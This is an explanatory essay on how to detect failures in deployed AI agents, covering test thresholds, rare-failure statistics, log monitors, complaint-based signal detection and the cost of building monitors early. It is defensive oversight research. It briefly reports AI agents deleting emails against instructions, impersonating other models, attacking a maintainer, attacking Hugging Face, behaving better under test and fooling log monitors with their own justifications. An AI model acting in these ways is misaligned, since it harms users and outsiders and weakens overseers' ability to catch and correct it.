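A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The developer sets a warning threshold, a score above which it will add safeguards or delay the release. The threshold should be lower than the score that would be dangerous, partly because test results are imprecise. If a model solves 45 tasks out of 100, its true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 55%, so the result does not show that the model is below a limit of 50%. Developers also need time to prepare. If scores rise by ten points with each new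 model, and safeguards take as long to build as two new models, the threshold has to be 20 points below the dangerous score.

These tests cover only the skills that someone has thought of, and a model that can do something won't necessarily tend to do it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that an experiment may show only that a model can misbehave when researchers deliberately prompt it to. Tests can also understate misbehaviour, because a model that infers it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

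Even a realistic test can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent goes wrong once in every 10,000 runs, the chance that *n* runs all go well is 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs.

| Number of test runs | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 122 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The first row uses the number of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July challenge. By the statistical "rule of three", after *n* runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 122 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs could easily pass such a test, but it would fail about 100 times a day if customers ran it a million times daily.

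The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one task 30,000 times tests that task thoroughly but reveals little about other tasks.

### Near misses

Counting near misses can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed to find a problem. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action once in every 100 runs, and a permission check blocks 99 of every 100 attempts. The action succeeds only once in 10,000 runs, so testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. If they also record blocked attempts, they need only about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt.

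Counting near misses works only where someone has set a limit. The hospital's booking software could block cancellations in a trial run because somebody had decided that the agent should never cancel appointments. Without that rule, the software would have blocked nothing, and the near-miss count would have stayed at zero while patients lost their appointments.

A rising count of blocked actions is also hard to interpret. The agent may be attempting the action more often, or engineers may have added a check that blocks attempts that used to succeed. To tell these apart, the developer needs to record the number of runs and both successful and blocked actions. If successes fall by as much as blocks rise, the new check is probably responsible.

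### Automated review of agent logs

Software can review every run, which no human team could do at this scale. But harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one in 10,000 runs goes wrong, a detector that flags 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would, over a million runs, flag about 99 failures and 9,999 harmless runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
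| Runs with the failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about one in 100. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 840 hours checking them all. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The same detector works well for common failures. If one run in ten failed, more than nine in ten alerts would be real.

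A second detector of the same accuracy, checking only the flagged runs, would leave about 98 real failures and 100 false alarms, so roughly half the alerts would be real. But this holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The models METR used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts often accepted the agents' own justifications, and a second model reading the same text might well have accepted them too.

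Some detectors look for a known kind of bad action. Others flag departures from normal activity, which works without a description of the failure but depends on a stable idea of what is normal. This is difficult with agents because a new model, tool or customer can harmlessly change their behaviour.

How soon the review must happen depends on the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitoring agents as they act and either stopping them or alerting a person when something looks wrong. Real-time monitoring is most useful when the stakes are high, the agent has wide powers or the action is hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a stranger. A weekly review may be enough for a draft schedule that an employee will check anyway. The paper warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly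 adjusted monitor may overwhelm staff or miss critical failures.

### Complaints and the reports nobody sends

Complaints can reveal problems that no designer foresaw, but most people who could report one don't. Medical researchers have measured how much voluntary reporting schemes miss by comparing them with more intensive searches for drug reactions in hospitals and general practices. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combines 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, the reporting scheme had missed 94% of the reactions that researchers found, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

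Under-reporting was still high for serious reactions, with a median rate of 85% across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases.

Six reports represent about 100 failures if 94% of failures go unreported, but about 33 if 82% do and 300 if 98% do. No standard multiplier can correct the count, because the reporting rate also varies with the type of harm. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 kinds of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of admissions, and could exceed 100% because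 the two sources record cases differently. A harm with many reports may therefore be less common than one with few.

These figures come mostly from health professionals. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) found that their reporting depends strongly on their knowledge and attitudes. AI users may report more often than doctors, because they can post a screenshot in seconds, or less often, because many will not know that the agent did anything wrong.

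Counts become especially misleading when both use and reporting are growing, as in this hypothetical case.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent performs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share that users report | 6% | 12% |
| Reports | 6 | 24 |

Reports have quadrupled, but the agent is as reliable as before. If the company knew the number of tasks, it could see that use has doubled, which explains part of the increase. To explain the rest, it would need to estimate how many failures go unreported, perhaps by having staff check a random sample of runs.

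### Finding a pattern in reports

Drug regulators rarely know how many people have taken a medicine, so they developed a way to look for unusual patterns in reports of suspected side effects. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with the corresponding share for all other drugs in the database.

Suppose a company sells many AI agents. It has received 200 complaints about its scheduling agent, 12 of them about cancelled appointments, and 5,000 complaints about its other agents, 30 of them about cancelled appointments.

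- Scheduling agent: 12 / 200 = 6%
- Other agents: 30 / 5,000 = 0.6%
- Proportional reporting ratio: 6% / 0.6% = 10

The share of complaints that involve cancelled appointments is ten times as high for the scheduling agent as it is elsewhere. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the two groups were alike. Here it is about 70, and the complaints easily meet all three criteria.

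A signal is only a reason to investigate. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, they found 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably reflected the disease the patients were taking the drug for. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, tested how much time the method could save. It looked back at 405 important reactions added to official product information between September 2003 and March 2007. The ratio would have flagged 217 of them (54%) before the regulators' usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It would have flagged 79 later and 109 not at all. Staff would have had to assess about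 seven signals for each one that came early, a far better yield than the log detector's one in 100.

The ratio can be calculated without a denominator, but it measures share of complaints, not risk. If the company fixed a login fault that had caused 100 of the scheduling agent's other complaints, cancelled appointments would make up 12 of the remaining 100, and the ratio would double to 20 even though cancellations were no more common. If every agent cancelled appointments equally often, the ratio would be close to 1 however serious the problem was. That could easily happen when many products run on the same model.

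Someone also has to sort complaints into categories before calculating the ratio. The list of categories has to include "cancelled appointment", even if nobody predicted that the scheduling agent would cancel appointments. Staff will probably file an unfamiliar failure under "other", so a company can learn from tracking the number of complaints in that category, just as NASA could have learned from the number of ozone readings its software rejected.

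To spot a rising rate in any category, statisticians often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge introduced in 1954. It adds up small excesses that would each look like chance. The rule for each new week is:

*new total = old total + this week's count − (usual count + allowance)*

Suppose there are usually four complaints a week. Each week, the monitor adds the number of complaints to a running total and subtracts five, which is the usual four plus an allowance of one. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, in this case eight, an alarm sounds.

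| Week | Complaints | Complaints minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | +3 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

The rate rises in week 5 and the alarm comes in week 9. A simpler rule that required ten complaints in a single week would still not have triggered by then. If use of the agent is growing, the usual count has to grow with it, or the chart will eventually sound an alarm just because use has increased.

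A lower threshold would raise the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms. With a steady average of four complaints a week, this chart would raise a false alarm only once every few years. But a company running 200 such charts for different products and categories could expect roughly one false alarm a week.

The method has been tested on the case of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of his patients. Guthrie, Love and Kaye (2008) describe a study that applied CUSUM charts to death rates in general practice from 1993 to 2000. The charts flagged 3.3% of doctors, including Shipman, but he was not the most extreme case, even though he murdered at least 142 people in that period. Investigators found no cause for concern about the others. Simulations suggested that the charts would need seven years to reliably detect a doctor who murdered ten patients a year. Many patients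 of family doctors die of natural causes, so the extra deaths were hard to detect, as were the heart attacks that Vioxx caused.

### Searching public posts for scheming

People who would never file a formal report may still post a screenshot when an AI system does something strange. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, investigated whether such posts could be used to monitor AI systems. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as open disobedience, so their totals cover much more than scheming as they define it.

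They collected posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of a behaviour for which an ordinary mistake was the less plausible explanation. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event and excluded experiments.

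| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The words for strong reactions make this method useful for undefined failures, because a user can be shocked by something that no researcher has named. The stronger model also gave each post a separate score for "unknown unknowns". But the main count still depends on a definition of scheming, so it would exclude harmful behaviour outside that definition.

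Most of the evidence was modest, with 516 of the 698 incidents scoring 5, 152 scoring 6, 29 scoring 7, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9. In one case, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after the user had repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a model pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged that most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, though some users permanently lost data.

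In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software project. When the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote about the episode himself, so the study's strongest case began as a report from an affected outsider. He was in a better position than Philadelphia's police because the attack was public and he knew an agent had submitted the code.

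The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7 times and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3 times. More talk about AI therefore does not seem to explain the whole increase. But companies released several more capable agents during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in what people post could also be responsible. If agents did two and a half times as much work and users became twice as likely to post good evidence of a failure, recorded incidents would rise fivefold with no change in the agents' behaviour. Checking this would require knowing how much work agents did in total, which data from X does not show.

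The model's scoring could also produce many false alarms. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested it on 52 posts that two experts had scored. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is good, but the researchers had selected the 52 posts to include clear examples. In the full search, only one post in 205 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave that score to 0.2% of the other posts, about 365 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more would be false alarms.

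A constant false-alarm rate could not have produced the growth, however, because false alarms would have risen only as fast as the posts, by a factor of 1.7. The rate would have had to increase, for instance because newer agents' ordinary mistakes look more deliberate in a screenshot. Even a person has difficulty telling a mistake from a deliberate act. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request or may be pursuing a goal of its own. Its written reasoning does not settle the question, since it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

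Users of X are more likely than most people to work in technology, so the search probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents systems used in hospitals or government. Employees often cannot publish their companies' transcripts, and some published transcripts may be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card reports, which are also useful although nobody can verify each one. The researchers also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents in their sample.

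The search period ended four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then, users had posted many examples of agents that ignored explicit instructions or worked around restrictions. A rising count of such posts could have given developers a reason to look for the same behaviour in their own tests. The public could not have learned from the posts what OpenAI's agents were doing, because it had no access to OpenAI's tests.

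### Self-driving cars, deepfakes and six phases of emergence

Public databases collect incidents that journalists or volunteers have already noticed. By October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents, described in 5,300 reports. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) explain that editors decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an existing incident, which slows the discovery of emerging patterns. They built a tool that ranks existing incidents by how similar their descriptions are to a new report. Such a tool will always propose a match, even for a new kind of failure, so an unusually poor best match might be worth an editor's attention.

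Even with faster editing, the totals would be hard to interpret. A count can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because people use it more or because the press covers it more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on epidemiology to address this problem. During COVID-19, governments could not wait for accurate case numbers, so they often based decisions on a broad judgement about which phase the epidemic had reached. The paper proposes six such phases for each type of AI incident.

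| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, possibly because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and uncommon for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity |
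| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

The method for assigning a phase first estimates when incidents happened, since reports often arrive late. It then adjusts for the amount of use and for media attention, and looks for lasting changes in what remains. It has been tried on self-driving cars, which have better data for comparison, and on deepfakes, which don't.

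The AI Incident Database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. From 2019, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

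When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which is a score of 0.06 on the same kind of agreement scale as before. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sources count different things. The database series included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. Still, anyone who had only the database would have learned almost nothing about California's collision record.

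Incident counts may also mislead if they are not adjusted for mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the counts. A falling rate is plausible, but the observed fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with a constant rate per mile.

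Because the automatic method failed, Abraham and colleagues argue that experts should make the final judgement. To illustrate this, they excluded the Teslas, read the individual reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. These helped identify the period of greatest risk in the California data. The researchers already knew what had happened in the industry, so the exercise demonstrates their approach but doesn't test it. A fairer test would give a panel only the reports available on a given date and compare its judgement with what happened next.

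The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular deepfake tools, giving less weight to older stars. They used Google searches to measure public attention. The raw count stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and remained high for the next 43 months. The shift persisted when they varied their model's settings.

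The algorithm dated the shift using the whole series up to 2025, including the data from after the shift, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have been warned nearly a year early. Someone running it in April 2022 would have had one month of higher values, which could have been chance. To find out how early the warning would have come, researchers would need to repeat the analysis for each month using only the data that existed at the time. Stars are also a weak measure of use, because they reflect programmers' interest in a tool rather than the number of videos people made with it.

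Choosing the phase also involved judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes since March 2022 count as "endemic, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues called them "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had structurally reduced the risk. Such labels can be very influential. The AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become a default business model, and four days later, a *Guardian* article described the post as a study.

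### Can anyone monitor for the unknown?

Records can capture a failure before anyone has defined it, whereas a detector has to detect something in particular. The hospital's booking log showed every cancellation, although nobody had created it to check on an AI agent. Similarly, Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its tests before anyone thought to search them for attacks on real companies.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that such records have a technical part and an organisational part. The technical part includes how people used the system, what its agents did, and any changes to their tasks or permissions. The organisational part includes design changes after release, the safeguards in place, and who approved each decision. For the calculations above, the records should also include the total number of runs, the attempts that a safeguard blocked, and the model version.

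General records still require choices about what to log. If a log doesn't show whether an agent attacked a test computer or a real company's, investigators can't find out from that log later. Keeping more records also costs money and puts users' privacy at risk. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough to let investigators trace what happened.

Records are also useless if nobody reads them, as the hospital's were for 39 days. CUSUM charts and reporting ratios can draw attention to a broad category before anyone understands the cause. People can also read a random sample of runs and ask whether anything looks wrong, which requires no definition of the failure. Staff who read 200 runs in a week have about a 95% chance of encountering a problem that affects 1.5% of runs. At that rate, they would need 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to have the same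 chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

The company is more likely to learn of a failure that rare from a complaint or an affected outsider. But once one report has shown engineers what to look for, they can write a detector and run it over every log the company has kept. Even if 99 of every 100 alerts are false, staff can quickly dismiss most of them because they are checking for one known problem. They can then find out when the failure began and who else it affected.

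## When is it worth building a monitoring system before the failure is visible?

A company that has kept its logs can search them once someone reports a new failure, but it needs software to search them and people to act on the results. It can build that system in advance and risk paying for something that never catches anything, or wait for the first failure and let harm accumulate while engineers build it. Scholars of technology described a broader version of this choice long before modern AI.

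### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people then know too little about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive. He summarised the first problem as "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in an essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change becomes harder because people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist change.

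Monitoring helps with only half of this dilemma, because it can reveal a problem early but doesn't ensure that anyone can correct it. If the hospital with the faulty scheduling agent had already dismissed its booking clerks, a manager who spotted the cancellations on 5 March would have had nobody to take over from the agent. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that readers often reduce Collingridge's advice to a continual search for errors. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and making systems less sensitive to mistakes.

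*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says that a sudden leap in capability could make mitigation impossible, and that early-warning systems may reduce the dilemma. How much they reduce it depends largely on how fast harm grows and how long a monitor takes to build.

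### A simple model

Suppose a new failure mode appears in a widely used AI agent. It causes harm at a rate of 1 unit a month, and the rate doubles every four months. A unit could be a million dollars or a thousand cancelled appointments, as long as the cost of monitoring is in the same unit. The total harm after *t* months is

*H(t) = (4 / ln 2) × (2<sup>t/4</sup> − 1)*

where 4 / ln 2 is about 5.77.

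An operator that waits learns of the first case immediately and then builds a monitor, which takes 12 months. Nobody can find the other cases until the monitor works, so harm accumulates to *H*(12) = 5.77 × (8 − 1), or about 40 units. An operator with a monitor already running recognises the failure and stops it after one month, when harm has reached *H*(1) = 5.77 × (1.19 − 1), or about 1 unit. Having the monitor ready prevents about 39 units of harm.

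Before the failure appears, the monitor has to run for 24 months without finding anything. Staff, computing and false alarms cost 0.5 units a month, or 12 units in total. Let *p* be the chance that the failure happens and *q* the chance that the monitor recognises it if it does. On average, building early saves *p* × *q* × 39 units, so it pays when

*p × q > 12 / 39.3 ≈ 0.31*

Building a monitor early is worthwhile when the probability of the failure, multiplied by the probability that the monitor would recognise it, is above 0.31. If both probabilities are 60%, the product is 0.36 and building early is better. If the monitor has only a 40% chance of recognising the failure, the product falls to 0.24 and waiting is better. When the failure is less than 31% likely, even a perfect monitor isn't worth building early.

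If harm stays constant at 1 unit a month, building early is never worthwhile. Waiting leads to 12 units of harm, compared with 1 if a monitor is ready. The monitor therefore prevents 11 units, less than the 12 spent on idling. Building early would be worthwhile only if the product of the two chances exceeded 1.09, but it can't exceed 1.

More generally, if running the monitor costs *c* a month, it idles for *T* months, it takes *B* months to build and it has a lag of *L* months, building early pays when

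*p × q > c × T / [H(B) − H(L)]*

This leaves out the cost of construction. An operator that waits pays for construction only if the failure happens. One that builds early always pays, and pays again if the monitor misses the failure and has to be replaced. If construction costs *K* units, building early adds *K* × (1 − *pq*) to the average bill, and the condition becomes

*p × q > (12 + K) / (39.3 + K)*

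With a construction cost of 10 units, the threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.45. It would rise less if engineers could adapt the first monitor instead of replacing it.

The other assumptions matter at least as much. Each row below changes one of them and again leaves out construction.

| Change | Units saved by a ready monitor | *p* × *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 0.31 |
| Harm doubles every 3 months | 63.8 | 0.19 |
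| Harm doubles every 7 months | 22.0 | 0.55 |
| Harm doubles every 12 months | 16.3 | 0.74 |
| Harm stops growing at 4 units a month | 32.2 | 0.37 |
| The monitor takes 18 months to build | 123.7 | 0.10 |
| The monitor takes 6 months to build | 9.5 | Never pays |
| The monitor idles for 48 months | 39.3 | 0.61 |
| Stopping the harm takes 2 months after detection | 55.6 | 0.22 |
| Someone else stops the failure after 3 months anyway | 2.8 | Never pays |

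Build time strongly affects whether an operator should start early. An operator that can build a monitor in six months should wait, even if harm doubles every four months. If construction takes 18 months, building early is worthwhile at a one-in-ten chance that the failure will occur. An early start therefore matters less for a simple reporting centre such as CERT/CC, which opened within weeks, than for a system like the Indian Ocean tsunami network, which took years to build.

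GPT-4o's flattery fits the last row. Users noticed it within days, so nobody needed an elaborate monitor to detect it. A monitor built in advance is most valuable for failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

The model understates the loss from waiting, because it assumes that the first case comes to light immediately. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its AI model had sent to Philadelphia's police. If the first case took three months to surface, the loss from waiting would be about 72 units instead of 40. But the model also overstates the benefit of building early, because it assumes that detection leads to action. American officials recognised the danger of the 737 MAX after its first crash and still let it fly. If there is only an even chance that anyone acts on a warning, *p* × *q* has to be twice as high to justify building early.

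### Capability growth is not harm growth

The model's four-month doubling time resembles some measurements of AI progress. Researchers track the longest tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, task length at least triples in a year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months or less.

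Other estimates put the doubling time lower. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts it at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires agents to succeed 80% of the time. METR later corrected some recent results downward by up to 20%, and it considers its tasks too short to measure the newest models reliably.

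None of these figures measures harm, so putting them straight into the model would be a mistake. The harm an agent causes each month is roughly the number of tasks it performs, times the share that go wrong, times the damage per failure. A more capable agent attracts more users, and a mistake in a longer task may do more damage, but the agent may also make fewer mistakes. If use doubles every four months while the failure rate halves, harm stays constant and building early is never worthwhile in the model. If use and damage per failure both double every four months while the failure rate stays the same, harm doubles every two months and the threshold falls to 0.07.

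The available data do not settle which is closer to the truth. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a campaign site's collection of 147 incidents, concludes that documented harm follows deployment rather than capability. The collection has one incident chosen to illustrate each failure mode in each year, so it can't show how harm grows. Its conclusion also doesn't fit the 2026 incidents that happened during tests.

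The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of scheming-related incidents on X grew nearly fivefold between its first month and its fifth. That is a doubling about every 1.7 months, faster than any of the capability estimates, but wider use of AI could explain part of the growth. It would be better to test the model with a range of doubling times than to pick one.

### The case for waiting

A monitor built before a failure occurs may be designed to detect the wrong thing, which means a low *q* in the model. If a failure is 80% likely, the monitor needs at least a 38% chance of detecting it to be worth building early. A specialised monitor may fall well short of that when its designers have never seen the failure.

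Early definitions are also hard to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that early decisions about technology and governance can shape what is possible for years. The report gives this as a reason to assess risks early, but it also applies to monitoring. For example, a government might decide which AI models to monitor by the amount of computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues report that recent progress has come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when they answer. A threshold based only on initial training would miss those gains, and once companies had built their compliance systems around it, some would have reason to defend it. The California report recommends provisions for replacing a measure as well as for changing its value.

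Monitoring can also invade people's privacy, even if it never finds a failure. The hospital would have to keep records of which patients had which appointments, and its AI vendor might want copies. Two years of stolen records would give a thief far more to exploit than two weeks' worth. Keeping only counts, or deleting patients' names, reduces the danger but makes a later investigation harder.

False alarms also make staff less attentive, which lowers *q*. Suppose a new monitor has an 80% chance of getting staff to recognise a failure, but a year of false alarms reduces that chance to 40%. The failure would then have to be 76% likely for the monitor to be worthwhile, instead of 38%. This problem affects an early monitor for longer than one built when a failure is already known.

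### When detection finds too much

A monitor can do harm even when everything it finds is real. South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, didn't include thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid became widespread anyway. By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*.

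Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) drew attention to this in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"*. They found, as *A decade of thyroidology* recounts, that regions with more screening diagnosed more thyroid cancer, while deaths stayed low and unchanged. Deaths should have fallen if the scans had been catching dangerous cancers early, and should probably have risen if the disease had really been spreading. Most of the additional tumours were small ones that would never have troubled the patient.

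Surgeons operated on many of them. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes the article's analysis of insurance claims from more than 15,000 patients who had surgery. Eleven per cent (more than 1,600 people) developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disturbs the body's calcium levels, and 2% (about 300) had a paralysed vocal cord. Most patients also needed replacement hormones for the rest of their lives.

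Thyroid cancer diagnoses fell once the problem became widely known. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* shows that the rate rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015, with no corresponding change in deaths. People with high incomes had more scans, diagnoses and surgical complications, but people with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease.

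*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea* followed 434,228 patients and found that mortality from the disease was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. Doctors may have started to overlook some dangerous cancers. They may also have found fewer harmless tumours, which would leave patients who were sicker on average and could raise deaths per patient even if no more people died. The study calls for further research, and until that is done, the increase is a reason to be cautious about cutting back detection too far.

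These tumours were real, but the mistake was to assume that each one would become dangerous. AI monitoring could lead to the same mistake if it found thousands of agents that had technically exceeded their permissions without doing any harm. A company that shut down every such agent would lose useful work, and a journalist who saw only the rising count might conclude that agents were becoming more dangerous.

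Korean doctors could in principle have found the tumours and left them alone, since the surgery did most of the damage, but few patients find it easy to live with an untreated cancer. *A decade of thyroidology* therefore advises doctors to exercise restraint before scanning, not just before operating. The pressure to act on a finding is the strongest reason to doubt that monitoring is harmless as long as nobody overreacts.

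### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died. The virus was new and resembled the strain that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes what followed.

Officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains had typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and spread widely the next. Some scientists thought major epidemics came every 11 years, which would put the next one in 1977. Others thought dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. In March, advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million.

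The epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, so the CDC suspended the campaign after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine. The programme cost the federal government over $100 million and state and local governments about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

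The original decision looks more reasonable given the cost of earlier epidemics. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all the losses from a similar pandemic, spending $135 million would have been worthwhile if the chance of one was at least about 3.5%. In 1957, only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. If the campaign had done no better and prevented only a quarter of the losses, the chance would have had to be at least about 14%. This rough calculation ignores inflation and the vaccine's side effects, but it shows why a sensible official might have gone ahead without thinking an epidemic likely.

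The soldiers' illness was a real signal of a new virus, and detecting it harmed nobody. Officials erred by treating the signal as sufficient reason to vaccinate everyone. One of CDC's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Senior officials thought that distribution would take too long, so people would fall ill and perhaps die before the vaccine reached them. They may have been right, but the problem they identified was limited response capacity. If clinics had been able to vaccinate people quickly, the government could have waited for better evidence.

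Such evidence was already arriving. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. A test on six people can't rule out a death rate of one in a hundred, but the results gave officials a reason to reconsider the campaign, which CDC's director said they did three times.

### How common are false alarms?

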